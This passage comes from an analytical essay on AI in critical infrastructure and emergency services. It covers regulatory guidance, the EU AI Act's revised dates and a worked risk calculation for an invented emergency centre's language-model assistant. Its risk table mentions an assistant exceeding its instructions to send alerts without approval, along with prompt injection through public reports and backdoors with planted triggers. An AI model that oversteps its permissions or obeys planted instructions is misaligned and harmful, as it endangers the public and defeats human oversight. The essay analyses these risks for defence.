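The one-way connection prevents an attacker from reaching the pumps through the AI system, but an attacker inside the control network can still falsify readings before they leave it. The connection also conflicts with some industrial devices that now come with built-in AI, because that AI may need the internet to work. CISA and its partners therefore advise buyers to ask suppliers whether the product can run on site and to reserve the right to switch off its AI features.

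The guidance is less precise about how many errors are acceptable. Its fictional example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". A company that copied it could tell whether the project had saved enough money, but would have no threshold for stopping it on safety grounds. The company should add one, such as a maximum of one false alarm per generator per month.

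Following such advice takes people and money that many operators lack. The CSET workshop, held in June 2024 and funded by Microsoft, brought together participants from five American sectors (communications, information technology, water, energy and finance). Crichton and colleagues report large differences in budgets, technical staff and usable data between and within sectors. A small utility's old machines may not produce digital records. Small operators also have less access to forums for sharing warnings and less influence on standards, so the standards may assume resources these operators lack.

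The workshop recommended more mutual assistance, as in the American electricity industry, where companies lend one another cybersecurity specialists in an emergency. Sharing the cost could also make red teaming affordable. If 30 water authorities used the same product and split the cost of a $90,000 test, each would pay $3,000. The test would reveal weaknesses in the product but not mistakes in how each authority had connected it.

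Crichton and colleagues also found that responsibility for AI risk is often unclear. One participant called it a "hot potato" that senior managers pass around. A small authority can fix this at almost no cost by naming one person with the authority to switch the system off, and a deputy for nights and holidays.

### The AI Act's high-risk duties and their new dates

Both sets of guidance are voluntary, but the EU AI Act will make many of the same safeguards compulsory for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, ensure that it keeps logs and design it so that people can supervise it. The Act's cybersecurity requirement also covers measures against poisoned data and crafted inputs, where relevant. An authority that uses the system must assign supervision to competent people with the power to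 intervene.

Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, as explained in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the original Act. The original text exempts systems in the critical-infrastructure category from this assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The new dates are:

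| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement, critical infrastructure and the classification of emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Older systems are those already on the market or in use when the duties begin. They come under the Act earlier if their design changes significantly. A benefits office that started using a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore run it until August 2030 before the duties applied, unless the design changed significantly. Suppliers often replace their language models, and an office could not safely assume that a new model leaves the design unchanged.

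The amendment also changed the definition of "safety component", which decides whether AI in a waterworks or power grid is high-risk. The binding definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property, although the legislators wanted to exclude software that only improves performance or convenience. A program that schedules pumps only to save electricity could therefore qualify if a wrong schedule might leave a hospital without water. The law firm summary *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (Paul, Weiss) reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying such systems.

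An authority can write the same duties into its next contract instead of waiting for the dates, while it still has some influence over the supplier. If it waits until 2030, the supplier may no longer have the records needed to show how it trained and tested the model.

### An emergency centre with an AI assistant

Suppose an emergency centre in a region with frequent wildfires and floods uses an assistant built on a commercial language model. The assistant reads text messages, web forms and transcripts of emergency calls, groups reports of the same event and proposes evacuation alerts. Each proposal contains a text and a map of the area, and an officer approves or rejects it. The centre and all figures about it are invented. In the EU, the assistant would probably be classed as high-risk because it evaluates emergency calls.

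False warnings and late warnings are both serious mistakes. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of a missile attack and took 38 minutes to correct it. In January 2025, western Altadena in California received its evacuation order about nine hours after the Eaton Fire began, and most of the people who died in the fire died there. Neither case is known to have involved a language model.

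The four-part comparison gives the following verdicts on the military findings:

| Risk | Attacker | Weakness | Operating conditions | Harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions or invented reports | Anyone with a phone | The same as in any language model | Anonymous senders, minutes to decide | Needless evacuation or a missed fire | As it stands for the possibility; with a different size for rate and harm |
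| Backdoor in the model | Someone at the supplier, or someone who plants text on the web | The same if the model is the same | A public report can contain the trigger | False or missing proposal on a chosen day | With a different size |
| Loss of the supplier | None needed | Dependence on one company | The centre works day and night | Staff must read every report themselves | With a different size |
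| Approval without a real check | None needed | Habits of attention | Few proposals, but many at once in a storm | A wrong alert goes out | As it stands for the possibility; with a different size for the rate |
| Harsher advice | None needed | Sensitivity to the wording of the question | No opponent who reacts | An evacuation larger than necessary | By analogy only |
| Exceeding instructions | None needed | Search for a way around obstacles | Depends on access to the alert system | An alert without approval | By analogy only |
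| Images crafted to fool a classifier | Irrelevant | Absent, as the assistant reads only text | Irrelevant | None | Not at all, unless the centre adds photographs or cameras |

Several of these risks need a design change rather than more supervision. The assistant needs no access to the system that sends alerts, because the officer can release them from a separate program. An assistant that exceeded its instructions could then write an unsuitable proposal but could not send it. The officer could still believe a false proposal and release the alert.

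The centre also faces its own feedback loop. A wrong alert about a fire prompts hundreds of worried people to call, and the assistant may count their calls as further reports of the fire. The officer would then see growing support for the wrong alert. The centre can break the loop by excluding calls that only refer to the alert and by showing the officer a separate list of reports that arrived before the alert.

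### Working out how many wrong alerts remain

Manipulated reports are the easiest risk to put into numbers. Suppose someone tries 20 times a year to provoke a needless evacuation, 30% of the attempts produce a false proposal or add a safe area to a real one, and the officer catches 70% of these. The number of wrong alerts per year is

20 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.8

The centre considers a further check after the officer's approval. It could ask a patrol, a fire camera or a river gauge whether the danger is real. If this independent check catches 80% of the wrong alerts that the officer let through,

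1.8 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.36

remain, or about one every three years. A cheaper option is to have a second copy of the same model read the reports again. But a message that misled one copy may well mislead the other, so suppose it catches only 20%:

1.8 × (1 − 0.20) = 1.44

Both arrangements count as a "second check" in a procurement document, but one leaves four times as many wrong alerts as the other. A different model would be better than a second copy, though perhaps not by much, since some attacks work on several models and both models would rely on the same false reports. The camera and the patrol are independent because they do not rely on those reports.

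The centre would have to measure the 80% catch rate. If it staged 50 attacks and the check caught 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, leaving about 0.2 to 0.6 wrong alerts a year.

### How the ranking of risks changes

To decide where to spend its money, the centre has to compare manipulation with its other risks. Suppose the assistant also makes four wrong proposals a year without any attack, and the officer again catches 70% of them. That leaves 1.2 wrong alerts a year. The region has ten emergencies a year that require evacuation, and with the assistant 1% of them go unnoticed until it is too late, which is 0.1 missed emergencies a year. If a missed emergency counts as much as ten wrong alerts, this adds the equivalent of 1.0 wrong alerts a year to the total.

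| Invented situation | Manipulated reports | Ordinary errors | Missed emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer only | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Officer and the same model | 1.44 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Officer and an independent check | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Officer only, 5 attempts a year | 0.45 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.65 |
| Officer only, who catches just 20% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
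| Officer only, a missed emergency counts as 50 wrong alerts | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

The checks are assumed to catch ordinary errors as often as manipulated reports and to let every genuine alert through.

When only an officer checks the assistant's proposals, manipulation is the largest risk. Once the centre adds an independent check, missed emergencies become the largest risk, because neither the officer nor the check can correct a proposal the assistant never made. Spending more on checking proposals would then do little good, and the centre would gain more by having someone read a sample of the reports the assistant left out. If attackers try only five times a year, ordinary errors are the largest risk, and spending on better instructions and testing would help more than spending on red teaming.

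The row with the overloaded officer deserves more attention than an average year would suggest, because an attacker can wait for a storm, when proposals arrive every few minutes and the officer hardly has time to read them. If the attacker made all 20 attempts on such nights, the centre should expect 4.8 wrong alerts from manipulation, even if its officers catch 70% on an ordinary day.

The table leaves out the loss of the supplier, which is rare but can outweigh everything else. If the model is unavailable for 60 days, about 1.6 emergencies will occur in that time. Staff who have kept in practice might miss 2% of them, which adds 0.3 to the total. Staff who have lost the habit of reading reports themselves might miss 20%, which adds 3.3, twice the total for a year with the independent check.

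### When to refuse deployment

Even if the assistant's total is low, the centre has to compare it with the total for its current process to justify using the assistant. Suppose staff currently miss 0.2 emergencies and send 0.5 wrong alerts a year, which scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 = 2.5. The assistant is worse than this with only an officer to check it (4.0) or with a second copy of the same model (3.4), but better with the independent check (1.6). A fair comparison also gives the current process an independent check, which lowers its total to 2.1, so the assistant is still better but by a smaller margin.

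The check can also do harm by blocking genuine alerts. The assistant proposes 9.9 of the ten necessary evacuations, and each one that the check wrongly blocks counts as ten wrong alerts. The advantage of 0.9 over the current way of working disappears once the check blocks about one genuine alert in 110, which could easily happen if smoke obscures the camera. The centre should therefore let the check delay an alert for a few minutes at most, and send the alert if the check is inconclusive. In a fast-moving fire, even this delay may be too long.

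The answer also depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a wrong alert. With an officer as the only safeguard, the assistant is better than the present system if a missed emergency is more than 25 times as bad as a wrong alert. Many people would accept that ratio, since a missed fire can kill dozens. But wrong alerts also do harm that the scoring ignores. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more Americans in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. The ratio is a value judgement, so the elected council should set it before the centre sees the test results. Otherwise the centre could choose whichever ratio makes its purchase look good.

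Some findings would justify refusal whatever the total. The centre should not use the assistant if:

- no independent source can confirm a danger in the areas where alerts matter most;
- staff fail a drill in which they have to work without the assistant for a full shift;
- the supplier can change the model without notice, or forbids the centre to attack it in tests;
- the assistant's advantage over the present system disappears when the least certain figures take their worst plausible values.

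If the whole system is refused, a smaller version could still provide some of its benefits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise starting with low-risk tasks, so this version would group duplicate reports and show officers the originals, but would not propose alerts. If staff now miss emergencies mainly because duplicates overwhelm them, it might prevent most of those misses. It could still hide a genuine report in the wrong group, so staff would have to check samples of the groups. But no outsider could make it draft an evacuation order, and officers would stay in the habit of basing their decisions on the original reports.
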